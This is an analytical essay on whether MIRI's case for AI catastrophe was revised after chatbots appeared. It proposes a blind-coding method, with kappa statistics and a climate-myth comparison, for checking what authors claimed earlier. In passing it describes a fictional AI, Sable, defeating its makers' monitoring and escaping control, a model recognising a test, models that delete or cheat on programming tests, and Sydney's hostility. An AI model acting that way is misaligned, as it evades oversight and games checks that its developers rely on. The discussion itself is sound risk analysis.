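- A fast takeoff means that little time passes between roughly human ability and vastly superhuman ability.
- A discontinuity means that one system differs so much from the last that what people learned from the last no longer applies.

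Harms pointed out that smooth progress can still be very fast. His example was AI 2027, a forecast in which steady trends lead to AI systems that improve themselves and escape human control. A discontinuity can also occur without self-improvement, if human engineers find a powerful new method.

Yudkowsky and Soares's own story fits the last description better than it fits an explosion. In the middle chapters of the book, they imagine an AI called Sable that destroys human control over the world. According to Harms, they deliberately made Sable unable to improve itself much until it had won. But in the story, engineers have Sable think overnight for sixteen hours, using new techniques, and Collier reads what follows as a sudden awakening.

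Several commenters disputed her summary. One replied that Sable's engineers, not Sable, had introduced its wordless way of reasoning, and that the book says its rebellious thoughts weren't unprecedented. He added that real training runs often combine several advances at once. Another agreed that she had got this detail wrong, but thought a corrected version would support her argument just as well, because during the night Sable does develop a new mode of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats its makers' monitoring tools. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that monitoring might also fail without a sudden jump in capability, for instance if the company relaxed the safeguards during a test that Sable recognized as a test.

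Whichever reading is right, the story doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is. A single believable story without an intelligence explosion is enough to show that catastrophe doesn't require an explosion. To show that catastrophe is nearly certain without one, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to rule out nearly all the stories in which people cope.

The book's online supplement says, under *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, that takeoff speed "doesn't affect the outcome" but that a possible fast takeoff means people must act soon. On this account, speed is inessential to the conclusion that "everyone dies" but matters for how urgent it is to stop.

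Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, treats the premise as a matter of degree. He argues that an AI would have the same reason to fear an improved successor as people have to fear a superintelligence, so most systems that could improve themselves would have good reasons not to. He concludes that this should lower estimates of existential risk but that other paths to catastrophe remain. Some defenders of the Sable story use the same consideration to argue the other way. If building a successor that shares its values is harder for an AI than taking over the world, the AI may take over first.

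### Whether gradual progress gives people more than one try

Collier and Harms both suspected that their real disagreement was about whether the argument needs a discontinuity. Harms thought it doesn't, because the stakes alone leave us a single try. He compared a superintelligence to an asteroid that people must deflect. They can learn a lot from earlier spacecraft, but they still get only one chance because failure kills everyone. Collier answered that Harms had defined the problem as a superintelligence able to take over the world, and that a misaligned superintelligence might not be able to. Biological engineering, for example, might need slow experiments that no amount of intelligence can replace.

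In a discussion under *The Problem*, MIRI's online summary of its case, a defender took the argument further by imagining a city raising a dragon. Once the dragon is strong enough to burn the city, everything the city learned from the baby dragon has to carry over correctly the first time. The defender said it makes no difference whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade.

A critic accepted that the two situations differ but denied that this makes failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He said that anyone who claims safety methods will fail has to explain which differences between weak and powerful AI would break them. He thought the frightening case was an AI that hides its intentions until it can win, and he saw no particular reason why methods for preventing this should suddenly fail just when a takeover becomes possible.

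The defender then supposed that two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. People notice twelve early and correctly imagine another six, which leaves six surprises. If each surprise has an independent 10% chance of defeating the safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 47%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 98%. The defender can therefore reach near-certainty without assuming a jump, but only by adding a premise about how fragile the safeguards are. The participants disagreed about that premise, and their main evidence was current models. The defender mentioned a model that deletes tests it can't pass. The critic replied that if people fixed such behaviour and the fixes kept working as models slowly grew, the fixes would probably work for somewhat larger models too.

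This argument about a first critical try is older than the chatbots. In 2022 Christiano criticised Yudkowsky's use of it, agreeing that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but saying that they can learn something from earlier failures. So a defender who relies on the argument now didn't invent it in response to chatbots. But if a jump in capability used to be the reason earlier lessons wouldn't carry over, she needs another reason, and she should say whether it supports the same degree of confidence.

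One critic in the discussion thought a three-year period with AI of roughly human ability would make a takeover about a third as likely. On that estimate, someone who put the chance of takeover at 90% without such a period should put it at 30% with one. A second critic said he would object less if MIRI claimed only that AI seems extremely dangerous and that our survival is uncertain.

The discussion began with a sentence in MIRI's text saying that as soon as AI can do something at all, it vastly outstrips people at it, or does so very soon afterwards. A defender admitted that this was hyperbolic and asked whether a milder version would change the conclusion. A critic replied that if you expect an invasion of the United States but don't know on which coast, you shouldn't describe it as an invasion of the East Coast, even if you would recommend the same defences either way. Readers can't assess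 an argument properly if its author includes a premise that she doesn't think it needs.

### Whether the kind of AI mattered

Collier also complains that MIRI's story stayed the same when the technology changed. She writes that Yudkowsky described hand-coded systems in 2008, and that the 2025 book reaches the same conclusions about neural networks. Chapter two, for instance, says that AI's values will be alien because developers "grow" it through training and so can't put morals into it by hand. But according to Collier, Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AI deliberately and expected its values to change suddenly during takeoff.

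Harms doesn't remember that argument. As he recalls it, nobody knew how to write down the right values or a process that would arrive at them. Neither he nor Collier quotes a text from 2006. The 2007 essay about the Outcome Pump supports Harms to some extent, since it explains, without mentioning takeoff, why values are hard to write down. If someone found a passage from the same years about values changing during takeoff, it would show that Collier is right about part of the old case.

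Duncan Sabien, the MIRI employee quoted earlier on motte-and-bailey arguments, answered a similar complaint at the end of 2025, writing that the question of symbolic AI versus deep learning was "never a crux" for Yudkowsky or MIRI. As he understands it, some of Yudkowsky's guesses about which methods would work were wrong, but the danger comes from any system powerful enough to do what people want from it. In his view, the large majority of possible systems that powerful don't care about people.

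Old texts give Sabien some support. Long before deep learning succeeded, Yudkowsky warned in "Magical Categories" (2008) that goals learned from examples could go wrong. The support would be stronger if he had also written then that the danger would be just as great if neural networks became the main approach to AI. A text that doesn't mention a particular technology is weaker evidence, because the writer may have assumed one without saying so.

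Collier needs a dated passage whose argument fails when the old technology is removed. MIRI's 2012 paper *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* comes fairly close, because it relies on somebody supplying a utility function. Nobody gives a chatbot such a function, so this step doesn't apply to chatbots as written. A proponent can replace it with the claim that training produces goals nobody chose. That may be a good replacement, and "Magical Categories" partly anticipates it, but it is a different reason for expecting the goals to be wrong.

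Yudkowsky himself has described another such change. Harms quotes him as saying that the 2025 book doesn't put much emphasis on the old idea that human value is fragile, because current technology is too crude to produce an AI whose values are almost right. The older worry was an AI that cared about love and happiness but not music and freedom. The newer one is an AI that learns a few things roughly right in training but pursues something very different from what people hoped outside training. Yudkowsky changed which premise matters and gave the technology as his reason, so Collier goes too far in saying that nothing about the core story has changed. His remark also shows that the technology affected the reasoning more than the phrase "never a crux" suggests.

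Sabien said that the choice of architecture doesn't matter to the outcome except insofar as a particular one might make reliable alignment possible at all. That is a large exception, because if such an architecture exists, choosing it could save everyone. For most of its history MIRI worked as though alignment might be possible. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI says that from 2000 to about 2022 it focused on technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, and that it has since turned to raising the alarm. The choice of architecture may have been quite relevant to whether somebody could solve alignment in time, even if it was irrelevant to the claim that AI will be dangerous unless somebody does.

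### When a conclusion should stay the same

An unchanged conclusion can be reasonable. If catastrophe is as likely with deep learning as with symbolic AI, then the success of deep learning is no evidence for or against catastrophe, and a careful person won't change her estimate. But an outsider can't tell from the unchanged estimate alone whether she considered the evidence or ignored it.

Probability theory offers a way to tell the difference. A person's estimate before she learns something must equal the average of the estimates she would have afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose somebody in 2010 put the probability of catastrophe at 90% and thought deep learning and symbolic AI equally likely to succeed. If the success of deep learning raises her estimate to 95%, the success of symbolic AI should have lowered it to 85%. Sabien says deep learning makes the problem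 worse because people understand grown systems less well than ones they build from parts. He should therefore agree that the success of a well-understood design would have been good news. The 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy already contained a similar contrast, so people did not invent this view in response to chatbots.

The same rule applies to how AI systems behave. Collier thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about current AI only when they help their case, and calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". They cite Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, as a sign of alien drives. She replies that developers have since made such open hostility very rare, and that the book should have said so. Harms answers that nobody has solved alignment even for current models, which still cheat on programming tests and sometimes behave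 bizarrely. He is entitled to count those failures, but if Sydney's behaviour raised his confidence in catastrophe, an equally clear success in correcting it should lower that confidence at least a little. Collier herself doesn't expect current fixes to work on much more capable systems.

Sabien compared MIRI's forecast to predicting that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will beat a human. Everybody knows it will win, even though nobody can foresee its moves. The conclusion is robust because it holds for any opening and almost any opponent. People can also base it on a great many games, which they don't have for superintelligence. Someone who is sure that Stockfish will win can easily say what would make her less sure, such as Stockfish starting without its queen or the human being allowed to take back moves after seeing how they turned out. Collier and Harms were arguing about whether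 people will be able to take back moves against AI.

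## A step-by-step method for reconstructing what was claimed earlier

Barnett and Bensinger chose their quotations after they had taken sides, and Collier and Harms disagreed about what Yudkowsky thought in 2006 without quoting anything he wrote that year. A fairer test would settle the rules before anyone searches. Suppose a defender makes a claim, R, after the chatbots appeared, and says it was part of the argument all along. The test has eight steps:

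1. Both sides agree on the wording of R.
2. They name the author whose argument R is supposed to belong to, and choose a cut-off date.
3. They list the texts to search before searching them.
4. Someone retrieves each text as it stood before the cut-off date.
5. At least two readers, or coders, go through the relevant passages without seeing their dates. They mark each one as asserting R, implying it, denying it or silent about it.
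6. Someone calculates how well the coders agree.
7. The two sides weigh the passages by how prominent each text was.
8. They reach one of four verdicts: R was anticipated and central, anticipated but marginal, compatible but unstated, or contradicted.

A critic who says the old argument included a claim that has since failed can run the same test with that claim in place of R.

### Wording the claim

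Climate scientists have faced a similar dispute. People who distrust warnings about global warming often say that scientists in the 1970s agreed an ice age was coming. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) tested this claim by classifying papers from 1965 to 1979.

Peterson and colleagues first had to decide what the scientists were supposed to have predicted. Researchers who studied ice ages did expect the ice to return over several thousand years if people had no effect on the climate. We can't infer from this whether they expected cooling within their own lifetimes, so Peterson and colleagues counted only papers relevant to changes over decades or up to a century. They also said that a consensus on cooling would mean many papers projecting cooling and none projecting warming.

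A different wording would have given a different answer. "Some scientists in the 1970s predicted cooling" is true, so someone defending the story can fall back on that weaker claim. The phrase "human values are hard" caused the same problem in the AI dispute.

To catch such problems, each side can write one sentence that would count as asserting R and another that would narrowly fail to. If they disagree about any of these examples, they haven't agreed on R yet. If they can't settle on one wording, they can test two wordings and report both verdicts.

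### Choosing the author and the dates

R should belong to a named person or to documents issued in an institution's name, for the reasons discussed with Ngo's list and the Mechanize essay. The cut-off date is harder to choose, because the evidence from language models arrived gradually. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, so Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, from June 2022, predates the evidence if that means ChatGPT but not if it means GPT-3. The safest cut-off is the earliest date when the author could have seen relevant evidence. If a later cut-off would change the verdict, the two sides should say so.

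The start of the period matters too. Peterson and colleagues list every paper they classified, so anyone can divide their results at the end of 1974:

| Period | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1974 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| 1975–1979 | 2 | 10 | 31 |
| Whole period | 7 | 20 | 44 |

Papers on warming outnumbered papers on cooling by less than three to one in the early 1970s and by more than fifteen to one in the late 1970s. The story about a cooling consensus is false for both periods, but it is further from the truth for the second. An author's argument can change just as much over twenty years of writing. If he asserted R in 2004 and never mentioned it again, that is weak evidence that his argument still included it in 2020.

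### Choosing the texts

Peterson and colleagues searched the archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal *Nature* and the journal collection JSTOR, using terms such as "global cooling" and "global warming". They also followed references in the papers they found, which made the survey more complete but harder for others to repeat exactly. A reconstruction can be both more complete and easier to repeat if it reports the texts on the original list separately from those added later.

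They left journalism out of the count, although people who repeat the cooling story mostly cite journalism. A favourite is a 1975 *Newsweek* article, "The Cooling World", which quotes four scientists by name, none of whom offered a forecast. Of two *New York Times* headlines from the same year, one pointed to cooling and the other to warming. Counting magazine articles would be a reasonable way to find out what the public heard, but not what scientists thought.

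With AI risk, leaving out informal writing has the opposite effect, because the main authors published much of their case on blogs and forums. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed only peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, though they recognise that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. On 27 September 2024, they found 233 entries in two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and 188 remained after they removed duplicates. They kept 110 after looking at the abstracts and 81 after at least two of them had read each paper.

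Many of these 81 papers describe an AI out of control as one that has become conscious, sentient or something similar. One author expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. None of this is in the MIRI texts at the centre of the dispute. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump has no mind, and Soares's broom needs only a score to maximise. Someone who treated the papers as the AI risk argument would conclude that machine consciousness was one of its premises, and might think that evidence against conscious chatbots refuted it. Bareis and colleagues may well be right about the academic literature, but their findings can't show what Yudkowsky or MIRI claimed.

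Recent research papers are an even worse place to look for the older theory. MIRI's technical agenda was about agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose. *Whose Safety?* (2026) estimates that this subject fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, so a random sample of papers from 2025 would contain almost none of it. The figures don't show that anyone gave up the theory, since its share could have fallen because other subjects grew.

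For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues assembled a corpus that includes about 28,250 posts from LessWrong, 2,138 from the Alignment Forum, 223 Arbital pages and 707 preprints. LessWrong covers many subjects besides AI, but even the Alignment Forum posts outnumber the preprints by three to one. They also found a gap in their collection after 2019, so a claim missing from those years may have appeared in a text that nobody collected. Their classifier for detecting alignment research had an AUC of 0.75, meaning it would rank a relevant text above an irrelevant one about three times in four. That is good enough to suggest texts to read but not to decide which ones to leave out.

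The corpus has at least two successors:

- StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* includes selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, with authors, links and publication dates. A maintainer has said that the public copy is out of date and that the code doesn't yet collect comments. This is a serious gap for the MIRI dispute, since Yudkowsky's "Well said" is a comment and so are many of MIRI's replies to Barnett.
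- The database behind *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post, has close to 4,000 papers. Its maker started with about 350, gathered roughly 8,000 that cite at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude read and tag the ones it confidently classified as AI safety. The method favours papers related to the first 350 and picks up few blog posts. It also starts in 2020, after most of the disputed texts.

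These collections are useful for finding texts, but the two sides still have to choose which ones count. Each could nominate ten and publish the combined list before anyone searches, so that the choice doesn't depend on the searcher's purpose. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, for example, openly focuses on the negative side of Yudkowsky's record because newcomers seemed unaware of it. That purpose is legitimate, and each example may be accurate, but nobody can use its examples to estimate how often he was wrong. With thousands of searchable texts, it is easy to find a matching passage by chance, so passages from outside the list need stronger wording to count as much.

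If the list is short enough, someone should read the texts in full, because word searches miss paraphrases and don't show when a word has changed its meaning. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) traces the word "policy" through OpenAI's writing. At first it mostly had its reinforcement learning meaning, the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Later it mostly referred to governance. Counting the word would combine the two meanings and make it look as if OpenAI had been writing about one subject throughout.

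### Finding the version that existed at the time

Texts that nobody can quietly edit are the easiest to date. MIRI published the debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), and the Internet Archive captured a copy on 22 October 2016. A capture proves that the words existed by that day, though they may be much older, so this one is enough to show that the text predates a cut-off in 2020.

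Web pages are harder to date. The standard fields in StampyAI's dataset include a publication date but no date for the latest edit. If someone collected *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* today, the note that Yudkowsky added in 2024 could end up in a text dated 2007. The remedy is to look first for an archived capture from before the cut-off, then for the site's own edit history, then for quotations by people writing at the time. If all three fail, the passage is undated, and the two sides should leave it out of the main result.

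A missing archived copy isn't evidence that an author changed anything. The archive may never have saved the page, or it may have saved a post without the comments below it.

### Marking passages without seeing the date

A coder should mark a passage as asserting R if it states R in any wording, and as implying R if a reader has to add a step that hardly anyone would dispute to reach R. Peterson and colleagues didn't separate the two. They counted a paper on the effects of doubling carbon dioxide as a warming paper even if it made no forecast, because scientists generally accepted that carbon dioxide was rising. They treated papers on the cooling effect of airborne particles the same way, so the rule didn't obviously favour either side. But most of the papers in the survey make no clear prediction for the year 2000, and a separate column would have shown how many scientists made one.

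Coders need to see enough of the text around each passage to classify it correctly. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 National Science Board report as saying that the present warm period should be drawing to an end, leading into the next glacial age. He left out that this would be some 20,000 years away, and he left out the next sentence, which said it was possible, or even likely, that people had already altered the climate enough to change the pattern. A coder who saw only Schlesinger's excerpt would call the report a prediction of cooling, whereas Peterson and colleagues classified it as neutral.

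Coders who know a passage is old may read it generously or harshly, depending on whom they want to be right. To hide a passage's age, the organisers can remove the date, the author's name and any mention of particular AI models, and mix in passages from after the cut-off. Coders who know the field will still recognise famous passages, and a term such as "outer alignment" shows that a text is fairly recent. The organisers can therefore ask the coders to guess each date afterwards. If most of the guesses are right, the coders weren't working blind.

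Hiding the date can also lead a coder to give an old word its modern meaning. After the coders finish, someone who knows the period should be able to challenge their marks, as long as the original marks are kept.

A language model could mark thousands of passages cheaply. But its training data probably included the later dispute, so removing dates from the passages would do little to make its marking impartial. It is safer to use the model to find candidate passages and have people mark them.

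### Measuring agreement between coders

Two coders will agree on some passages by luck. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic that allows for this, which researchers call Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 40 passages asserts R. The first says yes to 20 and the second to 16, and they agree on 32. Only one table fits these numbers:

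| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| First coder: no | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The observed agreement is 32/40, or 0.8. If the coders had answered at random, but with the same number of yeses, both would have said yes with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and no with a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The expected agreement is therefore 0.5, and

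kappa = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These coders' kappa was 0.6, so they achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Because they coded only 40 passages, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.35 to 0.85.

Kappa is most useful when few passages assert the claim, which will often be the case here. Suppose each coder says yes to only two of the 40 passages, and only one passage gets a yes from both. They agree on 38 passages, or 95%, but they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.47. The high agreement comes almost entirely from passages that are obviously about something else.

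Two critics who share a misreading will agree perfectly, so a high kappa doesn't mean that the coders are right. It is better to have one coder from each side, or coders with no stake in the dispute. When all four marks are in use, ordinary kappa penalizes confusing "asserts" with "implies" as heavily as confusing "asserts" with "denies". A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

The organisers can work out the verdict twice, once from the 14 passages that both coders marked yes and once from all 22 that at least one coder did. If the verdict is the same, they needn't settle the coders' disagreement over the other eight. If it differs, they should publish those eight passages for readers to judge. Peterson and colleagues report no kappa, but they list every paper under its class, so a sceptic can reclassify any of them and count again.

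### From the marks to a verdict

Peterson and colleagues used citations to measure which papers had dominated scientists' thinking. The seven cooling papers received 325 citations up to 1983, the neutral papers 424 and the warming papers 2,043. The cooling papers therefore made up about 10% of the total and received about 12% of the citations.

One paper, by Rasool and Schneider in 1971, received 144 of the 325 citations of cooling papers, and some of those came from scientists pointing out its flaws. Counting citations until 1983 may have favoured the warming papers, because by then most climate scientists had settled on warming. Peterson and colleagues had a good reason to continue past 1979, since citations take years to appear. The conclusion doesn't depend on the citations, because the number of papers also supports it.

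The four verdicts have different consequences for R:

| Verdict | What the texts from before the cut-off contain | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated and central | At least one main statement of the argument asserts R and uses it to support the conclusion | Neither R nor its importance is new |
| Anticipated but marginal | Some texts assert R, but only in asides or in discussions of something else | R is old, but any central role it has now is new |
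| Compatible but unstated | No text asserts or denies R | R is new to the published argument, and may be ad hoc or well supported |
| Contradicted | A main text denies R, and the author had not withdrawn the denial | The author has changed his mind or is misdescribing his old view |

The two sides should decide in advance which texts count as main statements. They can test whether R supported the conclusion by deleting R from the old argument and checking how well the rest supports the conclusion.

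Defenders are most likely to misuse the second verdict. An author who once mentioned R in a comment can truthfully say he had thought of it, but he has still revised the argument if he now rests his case on R.

If the old texts only imply R, the third verdict applies, because a reader had to supply the missing step. This verdict doesn't show whether the defender made R up or believed it all along. If the texts contradict each other, the verdict should normally rest on the latest ones before the cut-off, and the two sides should report the earlier ones as well. If an author receives the fourth verdict, the current argument may still be correct.

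### The Yudkowsky–Hanson debate, scored in 2023

Starting in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the LessWrong author 1a3orn went through their 2013 book to see whose predictions had turned out better. 1a3orn used a single document to reduce the temptation to pick especially good or bad predictions. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked whose view would have made the actual outcome more surprising.

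| What Yudkowsky thought and Hanson doubted | Whom 1a3orn favoured |
|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, would not lead to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI would probably arrive before computer emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AI systems would find it hard to share what they had learned | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI would be hard to transfer to others | Hanson |
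| Algorithms would matter much more than computing power | Hanson |

Two more questions were too unclear to call: whether AI would need the knowledge human civilisation has built up, and whether progress would come from a few big insights. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but that a reasonable person could call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson.

Commenters disagreed with several of the calls. Two would have given the question about sharing to Yudkowsky, partly because companies mostly train new models without reusing the old ones. Another answered that researchers have many ways to transfer knowledge between networks. 1a3orn treats sharing knowledge and sharing improvements as closely related, so this disagreement could affect both calls. Reversing both would turn a 3–2 result for Hanson into a 4–1 result for Yudkowsky.

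One of the two would have postponed most of the judgements, but thought it was clear that Yudkowsky had been right about very general systems and short timelines, and Hanson about computing power and huge investment.

Another commenter said that 1a3orn had misread Hanson, whose praise for Cyc suggests that he expected intelligence to require a great deal of custom engineering. 1a3orn replied that the post quotes that praise and counts it against Hanson. That is a fair answer about Cyc, but the objection also affects the question about human knowledge. Hanson said such knowledge would matter, and language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But he also endorsed the view that people would have to enter knowledge by hand until AI could learn for itself, and developers didn't build GPT-4 that way. Whether he was right about human knowledge depends on whether the prediction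 includes entering it by hand.

1a3orn's post also shows how the wording of R affects the verdict. In a later discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that humans can design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. 1a3orn took Yudkowsky's claim to be that *simple* architectures would work across many domains, and found no passage that clearly predicts this. With R worded this way, the verdict is "compatible but unstated".

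But in the passage 1a3orn quotes, Yudkowsky says he had argued that *complex* architectures would generalise, and that simpler systems then generalised even more than he had argued. The debate contains a passage much closer to this, where he says that nobody could replace a human in one job, such as biology research, without a system able to learn many other jobs. If R is "an AI that can do one demanding human job will be able to learn many others", he did anticipate it. The example about cars is still missing. He may have used it in another text or in conversation, or he may have remembered the idea and invented the example later.

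The scoring has weaknesses that a second coder would have reduced. 1a3orn worked alone, skimmed parts that seemed irrelevant, and thought any serious mistake would probably be a missed statement. In the post, 1a3orn asks readers to report missed predictions with quotations and page numbers, which they can do because everyone can consult the same book.

### What nobody can recover

Kirchner and colleagues note that alignment researchers also exchange ideas in semi-public notes and instant messages, which their corpus misses. Other discussions took place in offices and closed Facebook groups. A verdict therefore applies only to the texts that people could search, and "compatible but unstated" means that the claim doesn't appear in those texts.

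Someone may later release old messages to settle a dispute. A message with a reliable date is good evidence of what its author believed, but the person who releases it will usually choose the one that best supports their side. A complete log of a channel over a fixed period would be much better evidence, though even that can't show that the published argument contained R.

Surveys can preserve opinions that nobody published. In a 1977 survey, taken after a severe winter in the eastern United States, 24 eminent climatologists collectively leaned towards expecting slight warming. Peterson and colleagues mention this survey but didn't think opinions alone captured the state of the science. For a dispute about unspoken assumptions, though, a survey from before the cut-off might be the best evidence available, provided it included the right question.

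Even a careful reconstruction may not persuade many people. Ten years after Peterson and colleagues published their count, Kirtley's *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth* (2018) was still responding to attempts to keep the cooling story in circulation.

### What authors can do now

Authors can spare later readers much of this work. The simplest way is to publish a numbered, dated statement of the argument and leave old versions online. Each version should list what has changed and why. An institute can also say which of its staff endorse the statement, so that readers don't have to guess whether one employee's blog post reflects the views of the others. Authors can also save a copy in a public archive on the day of publication, which takes a few minutes.

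For each premise, the author should say how much the conclusion depends on it. For example, she might write, "Catastrophe is likely even without a sudden jump in capability, but I would no longer call it nearly certain." Readers can check that statement ten years later. If she writes it before the evidence arrives, nobody can accuse her of dropping the premise of a sudden jump only because the jump didn't happen.

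She should also say which observations would change her mind, and by how much. A reviewer of 1a3orn's post compared forecasters with astrologers, who are skilled at writing things that people will later interpret as correct predictions. If people still argue about how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, the reviewer wrote, it "might have been astrology the whole time". This is a little unfair to predictions about distant events, which may be too early to judge, but it is a good reason to add predictions about nearer ones.

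A prediction with a deadline can still be hard to judge. In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one person bet that within two or three years an extremely simple system would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency. Another set up a prediction market on it with a deadline of 2026. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as simple, and the bettor admitted that outsiders didn't know how GPT-4 worked. An author making such a prediction should name the measure she will use or the person who will decide.

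Some authors won't want to publish a prediction because it might help someone build a dangerous system. They can instead publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that anyone can calculate from the text but that doesn't reveal it. When they release the prediction later, readers can check that it produces the same code. An author could cheat by publishing fifty hashes and revealing only the successful predictions, so authors should number their hashes and commit to revealing every prediction by a fixed date.

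A critic who thinks language models have already weakened the case for AI risk can also write down now what future systems would have to do to strengthen it again.
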